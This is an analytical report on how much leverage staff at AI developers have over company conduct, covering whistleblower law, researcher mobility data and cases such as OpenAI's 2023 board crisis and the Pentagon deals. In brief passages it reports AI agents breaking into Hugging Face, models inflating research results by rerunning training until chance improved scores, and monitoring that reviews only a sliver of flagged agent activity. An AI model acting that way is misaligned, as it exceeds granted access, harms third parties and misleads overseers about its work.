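Google's weapons pledge lasted six years and eight months. The value of a temporary concession is roughly its yearly benefit multiplied by the number of years it lasts. If leaders have a 15% chance of dropping a promise each year, it will last 6.7 years on average. Halving that chance doubles its value, so employees may gain more by making a promise hard to withdraw than by making it a little broader.

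This arithmetic overstates the value of the weapons pledge because it counts every year equally. Leaders are most likely to drop a promise when keeping it would mean giving up a lot, which is often when it would prevent the most harm. Google kept its pledge while military work was a small part of its business and dropped it before the Pentagon wanted Gemini. Maven continued with other contractors, so even in the early years the pledge may have changed who did the work more than what the military could do.

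The protest had one effect that outlasted the pledge. In March 2026, according to a New York Times article that Turner quotes, some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven and they feared it might back out again. Their reluctance may have delayed the new deal, but it also gave Google a reason to show that it no longer yields to its staff.

In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 cases in which workers, citizens or others challenged an AI system or the people behind it. They found that success was "often partial, reversible, or limited in scope," and they advise campaigners to keep up the pressure after a first victory. They chose well-documented cases, so their study can't show how often concessions lapse.

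Outside rules can make a concession last. In 2022 Congress gave people with sexual harassment claims the right to refuse forced arbitration, so Google could no longer reverse that part of its concessions after the walkout. Under Turner's proposal, Google could still have overruled the review body, but a yearly report would have disclosed this to all of its AI staff. A recognized union would also be harder to remove than a commitment on a website, though recognition alone wouldn't give it a veto over military contracts.

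### What happens to whistleblowers

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied how whistleblowing affects people's careers. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group, and researched each one in news reports, interviews and academic work. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, but none involves the AI industry.

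The typical whistleblower was a well-educated man in his mid-forties at a large organization. At least 90% were insiders, and about four-fifths of those were mid-level employees or executives. Half first reported the problem internally, but at least 83% eventually reported it externally. This fits the idea that people often raise concerns inside the firm first and go outside when that fails.

Of the 30 whistleblowers, 13 (43%) clearly suffered harm to their careers, or 17 (57%) if we count four cases that are unclear because information is missing. Between 17% and 30% benefited, and the rest saw little change. Between 57% and 67% faced retaliation, most often harassment or unjust dismissal, and at least four people received death threats.

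An employee can't use these figures to estimate her own odds of suffering for reporting wrongdoing, because the lists leave out most whistleblowers. Suppose that 1,000 people report wrongdoing and 200 of them suffer for it. If 10% of those who suffer become famous enough for the lists, but only 2% of the others do, the lists will contain 20 people who suffered and 16 who didn't. The rate of harm on the lists will be 56%, although the true rate is 20%.

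The lists could also understate the harm, because people whose reports fail may lose their jobs without anyone writing about them. If 600 of the 1,000 suffer and 2% of them appear on the lists, compared with 4% of the rest, the apparent rate is 43% and the true rate is 60%. The sample is also small. Even if it were representative, 15 harmed careers out of 30 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

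Beri and Baker acknowledge these limits. Their study is better evidence that serious retaliation happens, even to senior people with strong cases, than of how often it happens. It also gives some reason to doubt that whistleblowing brings lasting reform, since at least 53% of the cases involved organizations that later had another whistleblower. But most of these organizations were very large, so the later cases may be unrelated to the earlier ones.

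### What the law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that this leaves a gap in AI, where a developer could act dangerously without breaking any law, for example by releasing a model without following its own safety policy.

California partly closed this gap with SB 53, signed in September 2025. The law applies to companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It is also illegal for a company to mislead the public about these risks or hide a serious incident. Any employee can report these violations to the authorities with protection from retaliation, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.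 But weakening the plan may be legal if the company publishes the change and its reasons.

Only "covered employees," whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, can report a danger that breaks no law. LawAI says it is unclear whether this means only a small safety team or includes, for example, everyone who works on information security. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model that might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents, one person at a time, would not qualify. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

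SB 53 does not protect contractors, although developers often hire them to test models for dangers. It also does not protect employees who go to the press. Covered employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act. The law also bans contracts that prevent such reports, according to the text on Counsel Stack. Contracts have caused disputes at several developers, including OpenAI, which once made departing employees choose between their equity and their right to criticize the company. In November 2026, AI researchers at Google asked the company to drop clauses they said could silence warnings, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026).

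California can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower. A lawsuit is a bigger threat, because the whistleblower can win damages. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

That rule matters because motives are hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections played no part in the firing. She denies the discrimination. Her colleagues can't easily tell who is right, and that uncertainty alone may discourage them from speaking up.

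Congress has not passed a similar national law. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect people who take warnings about AI to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss, and give those who suffer retaliation their jobs back with double back pay. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

The European Union protects more kinds of workers. Since August 2026 its Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of violations of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The protection extends to contractors and suppliers, though some member states may be slow to apply it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. AIWI, a group that advises AI whistleblowers, says the protection depends on having a contract under EU law, so it would not normally help DeepMind's staff in London. People can also use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*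 to report violations or harmful practices anonymously. But the directive protects only those who report breaches of EU law, so someone who reports a practice that turns out to be dangerous but legal may have to rely on staying anonymous.

The remaining gap in legal protection is wide for employees who object to military work. SB 53 does not count lawful activity by the federal government as a catastrophic risk, and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. A Google engineer who thinks the Pentagon might lawfully use Gemini to help choose targets would therefore get little protection from either law. She can still petition, join a union or resign, but she mostly has to rely on her own bargaining power.

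## Why AI developers might be unusually exposed to pressure from staff

Leading AI researchers may have more bargaining power than almost any other employees. In 2019 Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, said that researchers who disliked what a company did should "vote with their feet." He said there were too few of them to meet demand, so "researchers individually have a lot of power."

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) quotes this remark and tries to explain why AI researchers had won several disputes. In one, 50 researchers pledged not to collaborate with any part of KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared one of its centers was helping an arms company develop autonomous weapons. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons.

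Belfield uses a definition in which each side's bargaining power depends on how much it can hurt the other by refusing a deal and how well it can bear the harm to itself. He thought most of what determines this power favored AI researchers. Their employers depended on public goodwill and on highly skilled people who were hard to replace. Demand for those people exceeded supply, and they seemed willing to act together. But few belonged to a union, and many had signed agreements limiting what they could say in public. Belfield didn't assume the researchers' advantage would last, because he expected universities to train many more specialists and wondered whether the newcomers would share the older researchers' values.

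For the threat of exit to restrain an AI developer, five things have to be true:

1. Key researchers are scarce.
2. They can move cheaply.
3. They learn of the misconduct and mind it.
4. An employer they find acceptable wants them.
5. Losing them costs the developer more than the contested conduct gains.

The first four points have to be true of the same people. Suppose a developer has 1,000 researchers, 50 of whom it could hardly replace, and 300 researchers object to a contract. If objectors are as common among the 50 as among everyone else, 15 of them object. If the 50 are mostly senior people who helped to plan the work, only three might object. The company's leaders couldn't tell how many of the 50 object just from the fact that 300 people had signed a petition.

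### How scarce the key researchers are

Belfield cites estimates of the world's supply of AI talent that range from 22,400 to 300,000 people. In a newer and narrower count, the British company Zeki Data used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies in August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The count leaves out managers and executives and may miss some people in the relevant jobs.

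A company can replace most people in a group of 20,900. The argument depends on a much smaller group, such as people who have trained a frontier model and have good judgment about what to try next. Nobody seems to have counted them, but what companies offer them suggests they are hard to replace. In 2025 some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year, according to *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025). To keep people from joining a startup founded by its former chief scientist, OpenAI had reportedly offered bonuses of more than $2 million and additional shares worth $20 million or more.

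Beginners are in a much weaker position. At twelve large American technology companies, hiring of new graduates has fallen by about 65% since 2019, according to SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026). Belfield was right to expect more graduates, but they haven't reduced demand for experienced researchers. A doctoral student who started in 2020 could have finished by now without learning to run a large training project, because few places outside the leading companies can afford one.

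Scarcity also depends on what a company wants at the moment. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, lists 29 authors, 13 of whom have left the company. The team's work won a Nobel Prize, but DeepMind moved most of the paper's authors to other projects in the year before July 2026, so it may not have tried very hard to keep the team together.

DeepMind may have gained specialists in large language models and related systems, although Zeki also reports that it lost ground in large language models. Zeki's evidence is that these specialists were 19.2% of the people who left over twelve months and only 15.6% of those who joined. But DeepMind was recently hiring about two people for each one who left. At that rate, 100 departures would include 19 specialists, and the 200 hires would include 31. DeepMind could still be worse off if the specialists who left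 were better than those who joined, which these figures can't show.

### How often researchers move

Researchers move between rival AI developers. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Some of the other 40% founded companies.

Zeki's main measure is the number of people who join a company for each one who leaves. At DeepMind it fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 it was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. These numbers make Anthropic look more than seven times as attractive as Meta, but they depend heavily on how fast each company is growing. If staff grow by a share g in a year and a share e of the original staff leave, the company must hire g + e, so

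joiners per leaver = 1 + g/e

The table shows the result for companies that all lose 10% of their staff in a year.

| Growth in staff over the year | Joiners per leaver |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 100% | 11 |
| 150% | 16 |

Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic since 2022 and by 97% at OpenAI. If those rates also held in 2025, the formula implies that the number of people who left that year was about 7% of the original staff at Anthropic and 21% at OpenAI. Anthropic still did better, but by a factor of three instead of four. Part of the remaining gap may be because so many of Anthropic's employees were new, and people seldom leave a job they have just started.

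The fall at DeepMind is harder to interpret because it could reflect more departures or slower growth. Its research and engineering staff grew by an average of 27% a year. If growth had been steady at that rate, the share of staff leaving each year would have risen from about 2.5% to 27%. But if 10% had left every year, growth would have slowed from 110% to 10%, with staff no more likely to leave than before. The truth is probably somewhere in between.

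An older comparison had a similar problem. In 2025 SignalFire, a venture capital firm that uses its data to help recruit for the companies it funds, reported that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. If these are ratios of the number of people who moved, differences in company size distort them. Suppose one developer has 2,000 engineers, another has 500, and 2% of each move to the other. Then 40 people leave the larger company and 10 leave the smaller one, a ratio of 4 to 1, even though engineers at both are equally likely to switch.

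A company's age also affects these ratios. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so in 2025 it had few long-serving employees who might have wanted a change, while its growth created many openings for outsiders. SignalFire's retention figures show a much smaller difference. Anthropic had kept 80% of the people hired over the previous two years, DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%, so DeepMind was hardly struggling to keep recruits, despite the 11 to 1 ratio. SignalFire's 2026 report doesn't repeat the ratios.

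### Why researchers move

Researchers change jobs often enough that they could leave over misconduct, but most who leave seem to do so for other reasons. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that the recent departures were due to large cash offers, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. They didn't mention objections to Google's conduct, although these could have contributed to the low morale.

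Shares in a private company can multiply in value when it lists on the stock market, so a researcher who joins after the listing may miss most of the gain. That would draw people to Anthropic before its listing in November 2026 even if they did not care about its reputation for safety. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has worried that recruits were coming for the money and not the mission, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Researchers also told Axios that they cared about computing power, influence over what gets built and the freedom to follow their own technical ideas.

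Freedom to publish is another motive. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had tightened its internal reviews and was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, says DeepMind's staff losses coincided with this change. A former engineer said that people who had joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and suddenly had to build products. These employees feel that the company broke a promise, but the harm is to their own work, so they might not object to a military contract that let them publish.

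The leavers' destinations don't show whether they left Google over military work either. Anthropic would be an obvious choice for someone who did, because it refused the Pentagon terms that Google later accepted. But one in seven leavers went to OpenAI, which had accepted similar terms. Most of the twelve months that Zeki covers also came before Google's deal in April 2026. A better test would be whether the share of leavers going to Anthropic rose after the deal by more than Anthropic's growth and pay would predict.

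### What holds researchers in place

AI companies usually grant employees shares that vest over several years, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the unvested ones. Suppose a researcher would forfeit $4 million by leaving, and a rival offers her $3 million to compensate. She would lose $1 million by moving, so she will go only if getting away from her employer's conduct is worth at least that much to her. If the rival offers the full $4 million, even a mild objection is enough to make her leave. Unvested shares are therefore less effective at keeping star researchers, whose losses rivals will cover, than at keeping ordinary engineers.

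Misconduct that raises the share price gives employees with equity more reason to stay, while a scandal that lowers it may make leaving easier for those who had objected all along.

A work visa makes it harder to quit without another job than to join a rival. In the United States, a researcher on an H-1B visa can usually start at a new company once it has filed the paperwork. If she resigns without another job lined up, she generally has 60 days to find a sponsor, change her visa status or leave the country. The visa may hardly matter to somebody with several job offers, but it could easily stop a junior colleague from resigning on principle.

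In Britain, an employment contract can stop even a top researcher from moving straight to a rival. DeepMind has reportedly held some researchers to clauses that bar them from working for competitors for six to twelve months, while paying their normal salaries. Courts in California refuse to enforce most such clauses, so a researcher in San Francisco can start at a competitor much sooner than a colleague in London. AI can change a lot in a year, and the rival may not want to wait that long.

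These clauses mainly delay the benefit to the competitor. DeepMind still loses the researcher's work as soon as she leaves. The clauses don't stop her from joining a university or a charity, so they should discourage people who want a similar job at a better company more than people who want to leave commercial AI altogether.

### Whether researchers find out and mind

Belfield's evidence that AI specialists act on their objections includes a small survey of British technology workers. About 16% of those in AI said they had left a company because they felt its products might harm society, compared with 5% of all the technology workers surveyed. The survey is too small to measure the difference precisely, and people may exaggerate how much principle influenced a past resignation.

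Frontier developers may also provoke stronger reactions because they promise more than other companies. OpenAI, for example, says it wants advanced AI to benefit all of humanity. *Not Walking the Talk*, by Andrassy, Burke and Stern, tested how a mission affects employees. Participants worked for a firm whose stated mission was either to do environmental and social good or to create value for shareholders. Those with the social mission put in more effort at first. The firm then made a decision that favored either profit or social impact.

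People at both kinds of firm responded well when their firm chose impact. When it chose profit, those at the firm with the social mission reacted more negatively than those at the other. Reversing the decision didn't restore their effort to its original level. The firm's mission and choices also affected whether people intended to leave.

If AI researchers respond in the same way, a developer can't expect to get its old workforce back just by cancelling a contested contract. It could also be harmed even if nobody leaves. A researcher with $4 million in unvested shares may stay but stop working evenings, and her manager may never connect this with the contract. However, the participants at the mission-led firm were working harder to begin with, so even after a larger fall in effort they may still have been working as hard as the others. An experiment with a mission statement also can't show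 what people do when they have millions of dollars at stake.

Rapid growth may weaken this reaction. If a company's staff grow by 152% in a year, at least 60% of its employees at the end of the year joined during it. The minimum is 49% for growth of 97%, and 21% for growth of 27%. Many of these newcomers will have joined knowing about the earlier controversies. If Amodei is right about some recruits' motives, the people who joined for the mission when the company was small could soon be a minority.

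Employees who would object to a project first have to learn about it. Google's staff could protest against Maven and Dragonfly only after the projects became known, and a researcher who improves a model may never see how a customer uses it. AI could make this worse, because people see less of the work when AI does more of it. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, calculate from Anthropic's reports that automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of its agents' activity each week, and that people review about 50 of those. That is about one in a million of all records of its agents' activity, or fewer. If an agent does something alarming in activity that nobody reviews, there may be no employee who knows enough to object.

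Some people who learn of an incident respond by changing what they work on. OpenAI's research staff increased their contributions to safety and alignment by 77% between January and September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The company linked the increase to new hires, transfers and the aftermath of a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Managers probably directed some of this shift, so it doesn't show how many employees were worried. However, researchers who can move to the safety team have less reason to leave the company.

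### Whether an acceptable employer wants them

An employee who objects to harassment can escape it by moving to almost any decent company. Someone who objects to military work has fewer choices, since several of Google's main rivals have accepted similar Pentagon terms, but she can still apply to Anthropic. A researcher who thinks nobody should be racing to build more powerful AI would face the same problem at every frontier developer.

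The last group would have to leave frontier AI development for a university, a charity or a company that does something else. They would give up much of their pay and the computing power that many researchers want for their work. People also tend to become more forgiving when every employer in their field has the same fault, as did the job seekers who had to choose among three polluting retailers. The scarcity of researchers gives this group little power over any one developer, because a threat to join a competitor wouldn't be believable.

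Employees of the developer with the best reputation may also have no better employer to move to. A researcher who cares about safety and is disappointed by Google may see Anthropic as an improvement, but if Anthropic disappoints her, there may be no frontier developer she likes better. Such a company could have the most idealistic staff and still be less likely to lose them to rivals. Its employees might be more likely to object internally or leave the field.

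Researchers also have fewer fully independent employers to choose from, because the companies are closely connected. Axios describes frontier AI as a single ecosystem in which rivals invest in one another and use the same cloud providers. Google owns part of Anthropic, for example, so a researcher who leaves Google for Anthropic still helps Google a little.

The very best researchers can also get investors to fund a company of their own. David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's AlphaGo, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round of funding. A founder can set the company's rules on military work or publication, at least until it needs more money. Very few researchers can raise a billion dollars, but losing those few would hurt a developer most.

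### What losing them would cost

The amount a company offers to keep someone is a rough minimum for what it thinks losing that person would cost. If OpenAI offered a researcher $20 million in shares, it presumably expected to lose at least that much if he left. Ten more such departures would then cost at least $200 million, enough to outweigh the profit from a fairly large contract. If losing an ordinary engineer costs $1 million, 200 would have to leave to cost the company as much. This arithmetic is consistent with Turner's guess that Google would ignore the loss of 100 ordinary research engineers but might listen to a few stars.

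Employees who leave together can do more damage to an AI developer than the same number leaving separately, because research depends on teams that have worked together for a long time. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, had hired about 20 of its employees before she announced her own company. A star employee who leaves in protest could also take colleagues along.

But competition raises the gains from misconduct as well as the cost of losing staff. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $500 million by skipping some safety tests and releasing a model a month early. If each departure cost it $20 million, it would profit from skipping the tests unless it expected more than 25 extra people to leave. Employees can therefore win a dispute over a small contract much more easily than one over the speed of development.

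Leaders also have to notice why people are leaving, and the same mobility that gives researchers power makes this harder. In the summer of 2026, DeepMind lost a string of well-known researchers to rivals and startups, apparently for many different reasons. When that many people are leaving, executives could easily assume that someone who resigned in protest left because a rival offered more money, unless the person tells them otherwise.

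### Whether AI is making researchers less scarce

Some researchers worry that they will lose their bargaining power as AI takes over their work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that the company's agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The company cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents.

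The median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that would be $600,000, more than many engineers earn. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would sacrifice to keep their agents, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or four people on a team of ten. The question was hypothetical, though, and they were probably thinking of their least useful colleagues.

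Inventing a new method is much harder to automate. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to find a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model could use 3,000 hours of computing on advanced chips. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for slower training, and appears to have done so by copying older methods. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

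Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, so a person had to check everything. Newer models that had probably been trained on the published method still didn't fully match it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that progress has been exceptionally fast.

The two sets of results are fairly consistent. OpenAI measured success on tasks that researchers chose to hand over to agents, which ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Epoch tested a whole project, from the first idea to the final result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) also notes that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than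 half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

Automating the easier work could make the people who do the rest more valuable. Suppose a project takes 80 hours of coding and monitoring and 20 hours of decisions by a senior researcher. If agents do the coding and monitoring ten times as fast, the project takes 28 hours, and the researcher's decisions take up 71% of that time instead of 20%. An engineer who only did the coding loses most of her bargaining power, but the senior researcher gains some, because if she leaves, a larger share of the work has to wait for her replacement.

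As long as people still contribute something AI agents can't, agents protect a company from a walkout less than they seem to, because its rivals have agents too. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times. With that much help, a company could lose many researchers and still improve its models as fast as it did in 2024, but it would fall behind a rival with the same agents and a full staff.

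AI developers may not stay this exposed to pressure from staff for long. Claude led 26% of the AI research and development work at Anthropic in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Pistillo and colleagues, who say frontier companies expect to automate the whole process in 2027 or 2028. Even if that takes several years longer, researchers may never again have as much power as they do now. This gives those who object a reason to press soon for commitments that would still hold once the company needs researchers less, such as a recognized union or binding limits in a contract. Others have a reason to stay quiet and collect their shares while the company still needs them.

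## What AI developers' staff did after contested conduct, 2023 to 2026

The biggest threat to quit that any AI developer has faced came from OpenAI employees who wanted their chief executive back. On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, accusing him without giving details of not being "consistently candid" with its members. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day, and three senior researchers quit that night.

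Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered Altman and Brockman a new AI unit to run, and the signers said Microsoft had promised jobs there to everyone at OpenAI. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a mostly new board.

### Why the threat worked

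Employees can rarely leave a company as easily as OpenAI's staff could have. By moving to Microsoft, they would have kept their boss and their colleagues, and nobody had to look for a job. In the inequality p × L > C, L (the loss if the objectors leave) was almost the whole company. Some employees later told Business Insider that few of them had wanted to work for Microsoft and that the letter was partly a bluff, but the directors had no way to check that in two days.

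The directors ran a nonprofit and held no shares in the company, and one of them, Helen Toner, had reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. They still gave in, but investors were also pressing for Altman's return. The employees had money at stake too, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The staff's pressure is hard to separate from the investors', since Microsoft's job offer made the staff's threat believable.

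The episode is good evidence that AI researchers have power, but it gives little reason to think they use it to restrain misconduct. They can just as easily use it to protect a leader from scrutiny. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A law firm that finished reviewing the dismissal in March 2024 attributed it to a breakdown in trust and concluded that Altman's conduct hadn't required it. Either way, most employees signed without knowing the board's reasons.

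### The safety departures of 2024

Six months later, some of the OpenAI employees who worried most about safety left. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team working on how to control AI much smarter than people, announced their departures on May 14, 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023.

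That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI in April, told Fortune that departures had reduced the number of people working on the safety of highly advanced AI from about 30 to 16. Those who left made up nearly half of that group, but less than 1.5% of a company with more than 1,000 employees. Their work was also more useful for preventing harm than for releasing the next product. OpenAI could lose them without losing many sales, and it then had fewer people who would object to its next decision, which is the problem that worried Hirschman.

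Rivals gained from the departures. Leike joined Anthropic that month, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed in August. Sutskever founded his own company.

OpenAI also changed how it oversees safety. Two weeks after Leike and Sutskever announced their departures, it created a safety committee that included Altman. In September, Altman left the committee, which became a body of independent directors with the power to delay model releases. The departures probably contributed to these changes, but US senators had also questioned the company over the summer, and whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Leike had asked for more computing power and attention for safety research, not a committee, and OpenAI did not restore his team.

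### The exit agreements

OpenAI gave way much faster in a dispute over employees' own money. On May 17, 2024, Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman said the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. On May 23, six days after the first report, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from the promise not to criticize it.

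OpenAI gave up little by dropping the clause, since it says it had never used it. Refusing would have hurt the company more, because the threat applied to everyone who held equity, including people with no interest in AI safety. Press coverage and the risk of lawsuits also gave OpenAI reason to concede. So the quick result doesn't show that staff could have won a dispute in which only some of them had a stake.

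It did make later criticism easier. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, publicly called for stronger protection for people who warn about AI risks.

### OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon

In 2026, OpenAI came under pressure from staff and customers at the same time. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without explicit bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, the Trump administration said it was labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, reports that the contract allowed use for "all lawful purposes" but referred to existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI also planned to build technical filters to block forbidden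 requests.

Many OpenAI employees had signed an open letter that week supporting Anthropic's refusal. After the deal, Leo Gao, who works on aligning OpenAI's models with human intentions, publicly called the extra restrictions "window dressing."

Customers reacted within a day or two. A campaign urged people to switch from ChatGPT to Anthropic's Claude, which became the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026) mentions reports that ChatGPT uninstalls rose by 295%, to about four times the usual number. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes the app on a given day, about four in 1,000 did so after the announcement.

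Altman conceded on Saturday that the deal "was definitely rushed." On Monday, March 2, he announced that OpenAI and the Pentagon were adding terms to the contract. These barred the intentional use of OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance with personal data the government had bought. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement to use the models. The additions he described did not address autonomous weapons.

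The best-known resignation came too late to have caused this. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, announced on March 7, 2026, that she had quit. *A high profile OpenAI departure points straight at the Pentagon deal* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes her as saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got." She called her resignation a matter of principle and said she still respected Altman. OpenAI replied that the Pentagon agreement made its limits clear. Losing her probably hurt OpenAI's robotics program much more than its work on language models. The program included a laboratory where about 100 people collected data to train a robotic arm.

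It's less clear whether staff or customers influenced the amendment more. Altman first announced it in a message to employees, which he then posted publicly, and Kahn thought executives meant some of their posts that weekend to calm staff. But the amendment's content matches outside criticism at least as well. In a public question session that weekend, skeptics asked about commercially available data, such as phone locations. Katrina Mulligan, who ran OpenAI's national security partnerships, answered that the company couldn't protect against an agency buying it. Two days later, the new wording covered such data. The amendment didn't address Gao's broader complaint that the Pentagon could use the models for any lawful purpose.

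The most likely explanation is that both groups mattered and the amendment was a way to satisfy them while giving up little. OpenAI kept the contract, and the Pentagon still got most of what it wanted.

### The same dispute at Google

Google's April agreement with the Pentagon is a rough comparison. Staff objected strongly, but no similar customer campaign seems to have followed. Customers who disliked the deal also had fewer alternatives by then. Google was one of eight companies in the classified-network agreements that the Pentagon announced on May 1, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

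*'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) puts the number of employees opposed at about 600. This figure probably predates the count of 1,000 who had signed the protest letter by early May. Besides Alex Turner, Sofia Liguori and the Google director, the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch resigned over similar concerns and left DeepMind in October.

According to 王's *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (2026), Kirsch told the BBC that Google seemed unable to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and seemed to know little about them. He also doubted that Google's oversight was good enough for it to develop superintelligence safely. Google said it had a consistent process for reviewing such contracts and safe channels for employees to raise concerns. Liguori said that colleagues feared retaliation and that, in principle, she could not criticize Google for the rest of her life. OpenAI had dropped a similar restriction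 two years earlier.

Google announced no change to the contract in response. Staff pressure alone therefore failed at Google, while pressure from staff and customers together won a limited amendment at OpenAI. Two cases aren't enough to prove that customers made the difference, and these two differed in other ways. Google signed after several competitors had, and Altman had already admitted that OpenAI's deal was rushed.

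### Two cases with little visible protest

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualized images of real women and of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

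No group of xAI employees is known to have signed a public letter or walked out. By mid-February six of the company's twelve founders had left, but several of them had gone long before the scandal. Musk said the latest departures followed a reorganization in which the company had parted ways with some people. CNN reported that three people on xAI's small safety team had left in the weeks before the scandal, so the staff who remained may have been less likely to object.

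The company changed Grok anyway. It first limited image generation on the social network X to paying users, and in mid-January it said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain and California were investigating. A developer can therefore retreat within weeks without visible pressure from its staff, so in the other cases, a retreat that followed a protest isn't enough to show that the protest caused it.

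Anthropic's staff were just as quiet in public when the company weakened its best-known safety promise on February 24, 2026, and no mass letter or wave of public resignations followed. The company dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It argued that a pause by one careful developer would do little good if less careful ones kept going.

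A few departures that month came before Anthropic announced the change. On February 16, eight days before the announcement, Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers had just left OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, had announced his resignation a week before the report. He may have known about internal debates over the policy, but he can't have been reacting to the public announcement.

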